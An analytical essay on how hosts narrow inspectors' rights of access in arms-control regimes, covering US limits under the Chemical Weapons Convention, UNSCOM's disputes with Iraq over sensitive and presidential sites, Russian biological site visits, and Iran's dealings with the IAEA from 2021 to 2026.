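A host could block other INF equipment more easily. Under the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, the host could stop inspectors from bringing in a device if it thought the device could be used for purposes unconnected with the inspection. The inspectors could try to change their escort's mind. If they failed, the device went back to the aircraft or into storage, and both sides sent written explanations to their governments.

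### American limits on samples and inspections

A host's own laws can also take back access it granted by treaty. The United States ratified the chemical convention in 1997, and Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act the following year. The Act forbids sending samples collected during inspections in the United States to laboratories abroad. It also lets the owner or operator of the site decide whether its own staff or the inspectors take the samples. The government proposed detailed rules on sampling in the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999).

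Under the convention, inspectors should analyse samples on site where possible, but they may send them to laboratories approved by the OPCW if they consider it necessary. At some ordinary chemical plants, they need the host's agreement to do this. For those plants, the American ban on samples leaving the country uses a discretion that the convention already gives the host. The ban goes further in a challenge inspection, where the convention gives the host no general right to keep samples in the country.

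American companies reasonably feared that a foreign laboratory might learn their trade secrets from a sample. The ban addresses that fear, and inspectors can still test samples at the plant with their own equipment or use an approved American laboratory. But an accusing state would have to trust a laboratory in the country it had accused. The United States would also find it awkward to object if a government it suspected passed the same law.

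The Act's other exception is broader. It lets the President refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention allows a host to protect national security during a challenge inspection, but the host must still let inspectors in. A refusal would therefore be lawful under US law but breach the treaty. No president has yet had to decide whether to refuse a challenge inspection.

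The American Additional Protocol with the IAEA itself contains a security exception. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the US government's analysis of the protocol, explains that the United States may exclude activities of direct national security significance or use managed access around them. A host that excludes a place does not have to offer inspectors a substitute. The United States could insist on this because it accepts IAEA inspections voluntarily, but Brazilian officials indicated that any protocol Brazil signed would have similar provisions, according to Squassoni and Fite.

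### What inspecting bodies keep secret, and what they report

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits what inspectors can do with the irrelevant information they inevitably learn. They may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the suspicion, and they must not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Photographs and plans can stay locked up at the plant. If an employee leaks a secret anyway, the Director-General can punish them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. The OPCW itself is not liable, so a company with a valuable process may prefer to cover its equipment during an inspection.

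These rules give the host considerable control over publication. The OPCW can release general information about its work if its members decide to, but it usually needs a state's express consent to publish details about that state. The host has much less control over what the inspectors tell the governments that supervise them.

The IAEA's agreements make the same distinction. *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) bars the agency from passing on what it learns to other states, organisations or individuals, but lets it give specific information to its Board of Governors to the extent needed to carry out the agreement. Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must send the report to the Board. The state gets every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board before the Board acts on a finding that the agency cannot verify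 compliance. None of these steps requires the state's consent.

A host veto over findings would make the reports nearly useless. If hosts could delete findings, as some AI companies can from outside evaluators' reports, the Board could not tell whether a clean report meant that the inspectors had found nothing or that the host had removed what they found. The drawback of having no veto is that 35 governments may read about an honest host's plant, and some of them may leak what they read.

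The Chemical Weapons Convention protects the host's secrets without letting the host remove findings. After a challenge inspection, the team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its main office, and the report goes promptly to the accusing state, the host and the Executive Council. The host receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection, and the final report is due within 30 days. The host may point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it does not want circulated. The OPCW's staff adopt its suggestions where possible, but at their own discretion. The accusing state and the Council may have had the preliminary findings for two weeks before the host proposes its first change.

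## How access narrowed in Iraq and at Russian biological sites

Inspectors' rights to enter, measure and report can shrink after a host has accepted them. Sometimes the two sides rewrite the text, but often the text stays the same and inspectors can simply establish less than before. This narrowing usually follows one or more of six routes:

- The host claims a special category of site, with rules of its own.
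- The two sides leave some rules for later and never agree on them.
- The host attaches new conditions to access it has already promised, as Iran did after 2021.
- The host takes longer to let inspectors in, or cuts their time inside.
- The host restricts cameras, samples or other instruments.
- Someone other than the inspecting body gains control over the report.

Iraq narrowed access mainly through special categories of site, but it also imposed new conditions, delayed inspections and limited the instruments inspectors could use. At Russia's biological sites, the biggest problem was that a set of rules had been left to be settled later. Neither host could edit the inspectors' findings, but in 1998 a UN diplomat, rather than the head of the inspectorate, wrote the main report on Iraq's presidential sites.

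### The rights Iraq accepted in 1991

Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up the weapons UNSCOM was set up to find, including all missiles with a range above 150 km. UNSCOM could inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others UNSCOM chose. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996), an exchange of letters in May specified that inspectors could travel anywhere in Iraq without notice, enter any site, copy any relevant record, interview people and take photographs from the ground or the air.

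Iraq obstructed inspectors within weeks, and in August the Council passed Resolution 707, which demanded unconditional and unrestricted access to every area, facility, record and vehicle inspectors wished to see, and let them fly over the whole country. Under these texts, inspectors did not need Iraq's consent for anything important. Iraq also had a strong reason to comply, because the Council would not lift its oil embargo until UNSCOM reported that the weapons were gone.

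Iraq still hid weapons documents from inspectors. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the general who had run its weapons industry, fled to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to a chicken farm where it had stored a huge collection of these documents. Officers of the Special Republican Guard, a force that protected the regime, had been collecting and guarding them since 1991. Iraq first said that a girlfriend of Kamel's had told the government about the farm, but later admitted it had made this up.

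UNSCOM now wanted to find out who else was hiding things and where, which meant visiting sites run by the guard units and security services around President Saddam Hussein. Iraq had the most reason to keep these sites closed, whether or not they held weapons.

### The 1996 rules for "sensitive sites"

In June 1996 an UNSCOM team asked to inspect six sites, most of them belonging to the Republican Guard or the Special Republican Guard. Iraq refused entry to four, citing national security. The Security Council condemned the refusals on 12 June, and Iraq turned the team away again the next day. On 14 June an Iraqi pilot aboard a UN helicopter forbade it to fly over one of the blocked sites, calling the site "sensitive". UNSCOM had told Iraq the flight area the day before, and Iraq had not objected, according to the United Nations' *Report by the Chief Inspector of UNSCOM 150 on the helicopter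 incident* (1996).

Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, went to Baghdad to settle the matter with Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister. In a joint statement on 22 June, Iraq promised immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to all sites, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. Ekéus also issued modalities for inspecting a "very limited" number of sensitive sites. Inspectors would accept some delay before entering, while they watched the exits from the ground and the site from a helicopter, as Ekéus later told Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war (quoted in its chapter *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*). By 1997 no more than four inspectors could enter a sensitive site.

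The limit of four also gave Iraq time. Suppose a compound has 20 buildings and two inspectors need half an hour to check each one. A team of 20 can finish in an hour, but a team of four needs five hours, during which the host can move things from unchecked buildings to ones the team has already checked.

The label "sensitive" mattered even more because Iraq decided where to apply it. Iraq said the label covered the intelligence and security services, the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard. The special rules therefore protected the organisations that UNSCOM suspected of hiding weapons.

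The first test came within a month, as The Independent reported at the time. On 16 July Iraq stopped a team on the road to a site, saying that the route crossed "presidential areas". It did so again two days later, and Ekéus ended the mission. Aziz then offered a visit, which took place on 21 July outside UNSCOM's normal procedures. The site was a transport and communications base of the Special Republican Guard. Iraq said that vehicles moving suspiciously nearby had carried concrete pillars, which were the size and shape of Scud missiles.

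When inspectors returned to the base in August, Iraq delayed them again and refused to let their helicopter fly over it. At least two vehicles left before the team got in, and Iraq would not show them the pillars. Ekéus had accepted delay on the understanding that inspectors could secure the site in the meantime, but Iraq did not let them do so.

Iraq also narrowed other rights. In July 1996 it said it would choose which of its biological weapons staff UNSCOM could interview and set the guidelines for the interviews. Ekéus withdrew the team and refused to continue checking Iraq's declarations until the two sides reached an understanding on interviews. They did so in August, and interviews in September produced useful information. In November Iraq stopped inspectors from taking the remains of missile engines abroad for analysis, and did not allow it until February 1997, according to UNSCOM's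 *Chronology of Main Events*.

### Five categories of site

Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, took over from Ekéus in 1997. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997), he reported telling Aziz that the modalities "had not worked". He also complained that Iraq had excluded some sites even from those rules. In reply, Aziz set out five categories of site.

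| Category | Examples | Access Iraq would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Factories, warehouses, military camps | Unrestricted |
| National security | Guard units, intelligence agencies | Under the modalities, but not to the most secret rooms |
| Presidential and sovereign | Places where the president lived or worked, ministry headquarters | None, and no flights overhead |
| Civilian | Private homes and property | Only with the owner's permission, which Iraq was reluctant to request |
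| Foreign | Embassies, foreign companies | UNSCOM had to arrange it with the foreigners |

Resolutions 687 and 707 contained no such categories. Aziz would not supply a map of the presidential sites, saying the United States could use it to bomb them, so the Council could not tell how much of Iraq he had closed to inspectors.

Aziz agreed to improve access to national security sites. UNSCOM could send in more than four people if the chief inspector and the senior Iraqi official agreed on the number. Iraq would shorten the delays, and the chief inspector could go in at once to make sure nobody moved or burned anything. Butler found in January that larger teams were getting in faster. But Iraqi staff were sometimes going through buildings ahead of the inspectors, possibly to clear them, and had held up visits by questioning chief inspectors about their colleagues' nationality and expertise.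 He warned in the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) that such measures could nullify access after Iraq had granted it.

Aziz argued that the Council's resolutions covered access only in general terms and never mentioned presidential sites. This was a weak argument, because a right to inspect any site includes presidential sites without naming them. His better argument was to ask whether anyone believed Iraq kept anthrax in the president's residences, or would have left it there during such a public quarrel. But the presidential sites were large compounds with many other buildings. Butler suggested special procedures for the president's own home and offices and the existing modalities for everything around them.

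### The 1998 memorandum on presidential sites

The dispute brought Iraq close to an American attack in February 1998. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum of understanding with Aziz on 23 February. Its text is in *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998). Iraq again promised unrestricted access, but the memorandum set special procedures for eight named presidential sites. A "Special Group" of inspectors and senior diplomats, led by a commissioner whom Annan appointed, would visit them.

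The detailed procedures, in *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998), restricted inspectors less than one might expect. The heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA decided whether a visit was necessary, when it would happen and when to notify Iraq. Inspectors kept all their rights under the Council's resolutions. At least two diplomats had to accompany each team, but they could only observe. The memorandum fixed the list of sites under these procedures at eight, so Iraq could not add another. It returned every other site to UNSCOM's existing procedures, which reopened the ministry headquarters that Aziz had declared closed.

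Some 70 inspectors and 20 diplomats made the first visits, from 26 March to 2 April. Charles Duelfer, Butler's deputy, led the inspectors, and his account is in *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998). The inspectors saw about 1,000 buildings in eight days. If their three entry teams worked eight hours a day, they averaged less than 12 minutes per building, including the walk to the next one.

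The inspectors found no banned material and very little else. The sites outside Baghdad had no documents or computers, and most of the buildings in the capital were empty too. Iraq said it had cleared the sites because it expected an air attack. That was plausible given recent events, but removing evidence would have looked the same. Duelfer pointed out that Iraq had had more than a month to prepare and that the visits were not meant as a search. They were meant to map the sites for later inspections and to set a precedent for entering them. An UNSCOM official told the Arms Control Association that inspectors had not expected major discoveries. An Iraqi statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute nevertheless cited the lack of findings as proof that the allegations were false.

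During the visits, Iraq objected to satellite positioning equipment, detailed sketches of buildings and aerial photography, all of which could help an air force find a building as well as help inspectors return to it. When Duelfer insisted on the photographs, the Iraqis bypassed him and appealed to Annan's representatives, then to Annan. Annan supported the inspectors and Iraq gave way, but Duelfer still worried that Iraq now had someone to whom it could appeal a chief inspector's decisions.

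The diplomats mostly just observed, but a few argued Iraq's side against the inspectors. Iraq also claimed that inspectors could not enter a building without a diplomat. The procedures contained no such rule, and Duelfer accepted it for this mission only, because having to bring several ambassadors would make future surprise visits much harder.

A larger disagreement concerned the phrase "initial and subsequent entries" in the memorandum. Iraq read it as a series of visits that would end. Annan said that inspectors could return repeatedly, according to a US government news report, *Annan* (Aita, 1998). Duelfer proposed a sentence requiring Iraq to give 24 hours' notice before changing a site's boundaries. General Amer Rashid, the Iraqi oil minister, asked him to leave it out because it implied a continuing right of access. Duelfer agreed, and the question of whether access would continue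 stayed open.

### How inspections ended

In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with searches for weapons, and at the end of October it stopped UNSCOM's monitoring of its factories as well. It agreed to cooperate again in November under threat of air strikes. On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. He withdrew his staff, and the next day the United States and Britain began bombing. Iraq did not let inspectors return for nearly four years.

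Butler acknowledged in his report that Iraq had cooperated with most inspections of the sites under monitoring. Iraq's representative told the Council that the report had singled out five incidents from 300 inspections. That rate, less than 2%, is weak evidence about whether Iraq was hiding anything. UNSCOM monitored more than 250 sites, and a host with secrets at five of them could refuse access to those five and open the rest.

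The special procedures were only one cause of the collapse. By late 1998 Iraq doubted that any amount of cooperation would end the sanctions, and the United States and Britain doubted that Iraq would ever cooperate fully. The inspectors' slow progress at the sites they most wanted to see left both sides with little reason to change their minds.

### Were the compromises a mistake?

Ekéus told the British inquiry that the modalities guaranteed inspections of sensitive sites, and that every Council member except the United States and Britain welcomed them. According to the declassified American note *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?*, he believed he had no other way to make Iraq comply. He also argued that the modalities had won a commitment to inspections at any site and some new rights over documents. According to the same note, Baghdad then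 used the modalities to delay and limit access.

In June 1996 the Council had condemned Iraq twice in three days, but Ekéus's team still could not get in. If he had insisted on his full rights, he might have lost inspections altogether, despite a strong legal position. The compromise kept inspectors in the country, where they continued to monitor factories and question officials, and later that year they uncovered more evidence of concealment.

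Iraq's fear of spying was also reasonable. In September 1996 Iraq again alleged that the United States was using UNSCOM to gather military intelligence, and Ekéus called the allegation baseless. Press reports in early 1999 said that American intelligence officers had worked as UN technicians and installed equipment to listen to Iraqi communications, apparently without Butler's knowledge. Butler denied that intelligence agencies had exploited UNSCOM. A government facing air attack has a legitimate reason to hide its leader's movements, even if it is also hiding weapons.

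The 1996 remedy did not address this fear of spying very well. Joint equipment checks or limits on who could keep photographs would have dealt with it more directly than a four-person team and a delay at the gate. A fixed list of sensitive sites would also have helped, and Annan obtained one for the presidential sites in 1998. According to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, Hans Blix, who later led UNMOVIC, wrote in 2004 that the United States saw the 1996 rules as a limit on inspectors' rights, and that Iraq certainly did too. The compromise was meant to preserve the right of access, but it gave Iraq grounds to dispute that right.

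### How Resolution 1441 reversed the narrowing

In autumn 2002, with the United States threatening to invade, Iraq agreed to let inspectors return. Before sending them, Blix and the IAEA's Mohamed ElBaradei met Iraqi officials in Vienna and, in a letter of 8 October, set out practical arrangements, including landing places, escorts, communications and interviews. Iraq had accepted that the old "sensitive" sites would be open like any others. The letter could not settle access to the eight presidential sites, because the 1998 memorandum still covered them.

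The Security Council settled them on 8 November with Resolution 1441, which gave inspectors the same access to presidential sites as to all others and expressly overrode the Council's earlier endorsement of the memorandum. The resolution also let inspectors freeze movement around a site and interview people in private, and it made the October letter binding on Iraq.

Inspections resumed on 27 November. Six days later a team arrived unannounced at the Sijood palace in Baghdad, one of the eight presidential sites, and entered after a few minutes' wait. In February 2003 Blix told the Council that his inspectors had made more than 400 visits without notice and that Iraq had nearly always admitted them promptly. Iraq was slower to accept private interviews and surveillance flights.

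The 2002 procedures helped because they covered matters that could not prevent an inspection. If the two sides disagreed about where to land, for example, the inspectors could drive. The 1996 rules affected the right of access itself, because they determined how soon inspectors could enter the most important buildings, and how many could go in. They were also a response to Iraq's refusals, so Iraq learned that blocking a team could win it better terms. In 2002 the two sides settled the details before inspectors arrived at any site, and the Council then removed the remaining exception.

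The threat of invasion surely explains much of Iraq's cooperation, and nobody can say how Resolution 1441 would have worked without it. But Iraq was also under threat of attack in February 1998, when it obtained special procedures for inspecting its palaces. The threat was greater in 2002, but the Council also did not offer Iraq an exception to bargain over.

Better access did not prevent the war, which began in March 2003. The following year the American-led Iraq Survey Group, by then under Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had got rid of its hidden chemical and biological stocks in the early 1990s. The closed buildings had probably held documents and the regime's secrets, but no usable weapons. By keeping inspectors out, Iraq had made it much harder for them to establish that the stocks were gone, the finding that could have ended the sanctions.

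### The 1992 statement on Russian biological weapons

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme, much of it under Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits that followed, recounts them in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London research group that specialises in verification. The visiting teams' own reports were still classified when he wrote, so readers depend heavily on his account.

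The first visits to Biopreparat sites were by invitation. President Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to admit American and British experts, but the governments then spent months negotiating the length of visits, the size of the team and which institutes it could enter. The Soviet side used the time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The experts saw four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, their hosts used quarantine rules to keep them out of the plague laboratories. At another institute, technical staff said they were studying smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said some enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

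Russia inherited the programme when the Soviet Union broke up. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement to set firmer terms for the visits. Russia said it had ended its offensive work, and accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. Visits to military sites were to follow under principles the three governments still had to work out.

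This was a strong promise for non-military sites, because visitors could choose the place and time and did not have to prove a violation first. But Biopreparat was only the outer part of the programme. According to Kelly, the main remaining concern was military facilities, and Russia had promised only to negotiate about those.

### What the visits showed

Even the promised access to non-military sites narrowed as officials turned it into procedures. In May 1993 the three governments agreed on rules to protect commercial secrets, which limited recording and sampling and introduced managed access. The formal notice period was 24 hours, but because of the distances involved, the visiting side sometimes announced a visit on Friday and arrived on Monday.

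Each round covered only four sites, so the definition of a site mattered a great deal. The chemical plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors suspected. Russia treated each legal entity as a separate site, so the visitors had to give up a visit elsewhere for each neighbour they wanted to see.

American and British teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. At the first three sites they found signs of past weapons work, such as large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and space for filling weapons. Some laboratories had far stricter containment than their current work required. These findings matched what Pasechnik had said, and information from a second defector helped the teams judge their hosts' explanations. The teams still lacked conclusive proof and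 could not tell whether Russia had stopped the work.

In return, Russian experts visited two Pfizer sites and a government animal disease centre in the United States, and a vaccine company in Liverpool, in February and March 1994. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before the company would let the Russians in. Kelly believes that the American drug industry's anger contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

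In his view, reciprocity drew attention away from the Soviet programme and let Moscow make accusations of its own, but it also kept the process going. The directors of secret institutes may have found it easier to accept foreign visitors when their own side was visiting American laboratories too.

### Why the process stopped

In April 1994 officials met in London to discuss access to military sites and "Rules of the Road" for future visits. The rules allowed two days per visit, kept the narrow definition of a site and required both sides to agree on the visit's objectives. The last condition was probably the most damaging, because it let the host veto the visitors' questions.

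At the same meeting, the Americans and British gave confidential accounts of their former weapons programmes. Russia did not reciprocate until October, and its presentation fell well short of what the other two expected. Without a full account of Russia's past programme, visitors had little except intelligence to check a site against.

Talks continued into 1995, but the list of disagreements grew. The parties could not agree on access to old Soviet facilities in newly independent countries, or on sites that had been active before 1975. No American or British team entered a Russian military biological site under the statement. The process ended in April 1996 with a letter from Russian foreign minister Yevgeny Primakov to US Secretary of State Warren Christopher, who did not reply.

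That unanswered letter suggests that Russian obstruction, the usual explanation, was not the only reason inspectors were kept out. Kelly blames Russia's refusal to account for its programme and open its military sites, but he also describes a collective loss of resolve. In the mid-1990s, the United States and Britain wanted Russia's help on many other problems, most of which looked easier to solve. The statement set no deadline for agreeing on military visits and did not require any outside body to act when the talks failed.

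Different drafting could have made delay less useful to Russia. The statement could have applied the rules for non-military sites to military ones until the parties agreed on other rules, much as the IAEA can use the Additional Protocol before its subsidiary arrangements are finished. Russia might well have refused to sign such a text, but the United States and Britain would then have learned in September 1992 that the military sites were closed, instead of spending the next three years negotiating how to visit them.

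## How access narrowed in Iran, 2021 to 2026

Russia kept visitors out of its military laboratories because the three governments never agreed on rules for visiting them. It was harder for Iran to do the same, because its 1974 safeguards agreement already obliges it to admit IAEA inspectors to its declared nuclear plants. Iran accepts that the agreement is in force, but since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it has argued that it cannot carry out the agreement normally while under threat. Iran and the IAEA tried to work around this dispute with a procedural agreement, signed in Cairo that September. Over the next five months, inspectors visited almost every undamaged plant and none of the bombed ones.

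### What the IAEA lost in 2021 and 2022

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran let the IAEA monitor more than its safeguards agreement required, including the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018 and brought back its sanctions. In December 2020 Iran's parliament ordered the government to end the extra monitoring unless Iran got sanctions relief, and the government chose 23 February 2021 as the end date.

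Two days before that date, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, agreed in Tehran to a temporary understanding of up to three months. The agency's cameras would keep recording, but Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. The recordings preserved evidence that inspectors could not yet see. The two sides extended the understanding once, by a month, and then let it lapse, although the cameras stayed up. In June 2022 the IAEA's Board criticised Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran took down 27 cameras.

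Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), Grossi told the Board that inspectors had made no complementary access visits in Iran since then. Because they could not enter the workshops either, the agency did not know how many centrifuges Iran had. A country could equip a small secret enrichment plant with centrifuges that inspectors had not counted.

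Iran was free to withdraw much of this access because it had never ratified the Protocol. On the same day, it also dropped modified Code 3.1, which requires early notice of new plants, but it had a weaker case for doing so. Iran had accepted that rule in 2003, and its safeguards agreement requires the IAEA's consent to any change, as Grossi reminded the Board in his November report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In Hohfeld's terms, the agency had an immunity against Iran changing the rule alone, but Iran ignored it.

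On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Under the modified code, Iran should have told the agency when it decided to build the plant. Inspectors planned their first visit for 13 June, but Israel attacked that day and the IAEA cancelled the visit. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was inside a network of tunnels that the attackers had also bombed (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

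### The June 2025 attacks and the suspension law

The attacks lasted 12 days, and the United States joined on 22 June. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that the IAEA knew to be operating. The agency stopped its inspections with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when the attacks began. At 60%, this stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the total. They aim to check such material every month, but they have not seen any of it since the attacks began.

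On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any material it moved out of a safeguarded plant. The IAEA's September 2025 report, also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, describes the exchange. Iran has not told the agency what it did with the uranium.

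On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until Iran's Supreme National Security Council, which sets defence and security policy, decided that certain conditions had been met. The law also barred inspectors from entering Iran and prohibited new surveillance cameras at nuclear plants, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The council would now decide whether Iran honoured the IAEA's inspection notices. It evidently could make exceptions, because inspectors went to the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant on 27 and 28 August.

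### What Iran proposed before Cairo

In August Iran told the IAEA that it wanted "separate arrangements" for their future dealings, and on the 14th it sent a draft. For undamaged plants, the agency would request each inspection "on a case by case basis". For damaged ones, Iran would deliver a report within a month of finalising the arrangement, and the two sides would then negotiate how to cooperate.

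Under the first of these terms, the IAEA could only have requested inspections that it already had a right to carry out. Grossi rejected it the next day. He offered to discuss how inspectors would reach the bombed plants and to take account of Iran's security concerns, but only within the existing safeguards agreement. The IAEA would continue to give notice of inspections at undamaged plants.

He and Araghchi signed the final text in Cairo on 9 September. It is confidential, as Grossi explained to the Board the following day in a statement (IAEA, 2025), because it is a document for implementing safeguards. His later reports summarise its main terms:

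- It sets out procedures for inspections and notifications, covering all declared nuclear plants and material in Iran.
- For undamaged plants, the IAEA continues to give advance notice of inspections.
- For bombed plants, Iran provides a report on the plants and their nuclear material "at the earliest possible time".
- Technical staff review how to apply safeguards at each plant.
- Neither side's rights and obligations under the safeguards agreement change.

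The IAEA did well on undamaged plants, where the requirement for case-by-case requests disappeared. It also obtained the most important clause in a procedural text, one that preserves existing rights. For the bombed plants, the final terms may have been worse for the IAEA than those in Iran's own draft. The draft's deadline would have required Iran to report by about 9 October. The agreed wording, "the earliest possible time", let Iran argue about what was possible. The safeguards agreement separately requires such a report "without delay", but Iran was already ignoring that requirement.

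### Grossi's reading and Araghchi's

Grossi told the Board that the procedures "include all facilities and installations in Iran", according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. Iran would report on the attacked plants under its new internal procedures, and these reports would open the way to inspections there. He expected cooperation to resume at once.

Araghchi gave a different account on Iranian television the same day. He said that the agreement currently gave inspectors access only to Bushehr, and that the two sides would have to discuss access later, based on reports Iran had yet to write. Reuters' *Iran says more talks needed to bring about IAEA inspections* (2025) quotes both men.

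Both accounts can be true for the bombed plants. Grossi described which plants the agreement covered, and Araghchi described which ones inspectors could enter that week. An agreement can cover a plant but require a report and another negotiation before inspectors enter. The accounts conflict over the undamaged plants other than Bushehr. If the IAEA could give notice there in the ordinary way, Iran had a duty to admit inspectors, and Araghchi was wrong to say that only Bushehr was open.

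Each man was also speaking to an audience that could wreck the deal. Grossi needed to show 35 governments that he had not bargained away the agency's rights. Araghchi faced members of parliament who doubted the government had authority to sign. He told them that the Supreme National Security Council had approved both the negotiations and the agreement, Iran International reported.

The council then published its own interpretation in a statement carried by Eghtesad Online (2025). Iran would report on the bombed plants only when security conditions allowed and the council approved. The two sides would have to agree on how to follow up the report, and the council would have to confirm any step before Iran carried it out. Iran would halt everything if anyone took hostile action against it, such as reviving old UN sanctions.

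### The six questions applied to Cairo

The table applies the six questions from the comparison of procedural and substantive terms. The text is confidential, so the answers combine Grossi's summaries with the council's statements.

| Question | Undamaged plants | Bombed plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a visit happens? | The IAEA, by notice, though Iran's council claimed the final say | Iran's council, after Iran has sent its report |
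| Where may inspectors go? | Every declared plant | Every declared plant, once the two sides agree how |
| How soon? | After the usual notice | No date |
| What may they see and measure? | What the safeguards agreement allows, with a technical review | The same in principle, by methods they have yet to agree |
| What may they take away and report? | No known change | No known change, but Iran reports first |
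| What follows a refusal? | No known new consequence | No known new consequence |

Cairo was a useful procedural agreement for the undamaged plants, because it arranged visits that the IAEA already had a right to make. For the bombed plants, it left the most important questions for Iran to answer. Grossi could still say that Iran owed the agency access to them under the 1974 agreement, but Cairo set no date after which he could say that Iran had broken its word.

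The condition about sanctions made this worse, because the IAEA had no control over it. The 2015 deal let its remaining members restore the UN's earlier sanctions through snapback, a procedure that Russia and China could not veto. Britain, France and Germany had begun it in late August and would lose the power to use it in October. They offered to delay if Iran met its safeguards obligations, dealt with its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

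The sanctions returned on 28 September, 19 days after the signing in Cairo. The three governments said that day that Iran had not engaged seriously. Two days earlier, Araghchi had said that he had made workable proposals and that France had failed to win American approval for a compromise. The Europeans understandably refused to trade their strongest means of pressure for an agreement without dates. But Iran had said that the return of sanctions would end the agreement, and the IAEA could not stop either side.

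### Visits to undamaged plants, and the end of the agreement

The IAEA tested the agreement immediately, giving notice on 10 September 2025 of inspections at four undamaged plants in Tehran and the next day of seven more inspections at Isfahan. Iran at first allowed work at only one of these sites, the Tehran Research Reactor. On 6 October the agency complained that Iran had still not let its inspectors in despite 14 days' notice.

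Access then improved, even though the sanctions had returned and the council had announced that cooperation would effectively stop. By 12 November inspectors had visited seven of the 13 undamaged plants, and a team was on its way to Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA that it had allowed 11 inspections since the end of August, and that any cooperation depended on the council's decision. This suited Iran, which could point to a growing number of visits while treating each one as a favour.

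On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking Grossi to report regularly on Iran's uranium stockpile. The same day, Iran wrote to tell him that the Cairo agreement was terminated. Iranian officials had already called it void after the sanctions returned. JNS reported that Ali Larijani, the council's secretary, had said the IAEA could send any requests to the council for review.

Inspectors kept visiting sites after the agreement ended, including a nuclear waste store at Karaj in February 2026, nearly three months later. By the end of that month they had been to 12 of the 13 undamaged plants at least once since the attacks, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The thirteenth was a power station early in construction, with no nuclear material. The IAEA's record contradicts *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*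 (Liechtenstein, 2026), which reported that inspectors had been only to Bushehr since June 2025.

The clause protecting existing rights had its intended legal effect, since the IAEA kept giving notice under the safeguards agreement after Cairo, as it had before. It is less clear that Cairo produced any of the visits, because the first came before it and the last after it. The agreement may have made it easier for officials in Tehran to let inspectors back in. The agreement achieved nothing at the eight declared plants damaged in the attacks or at the new Isfahan enrichment plant. Iran never supplied the report that was supposed to come first.

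### Can a state suspend inspections because it is under attack?

In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran's declared nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It added that removing the threats would allow more cooperation. Grossi answered the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. He has repeatedly told Iran that it may not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

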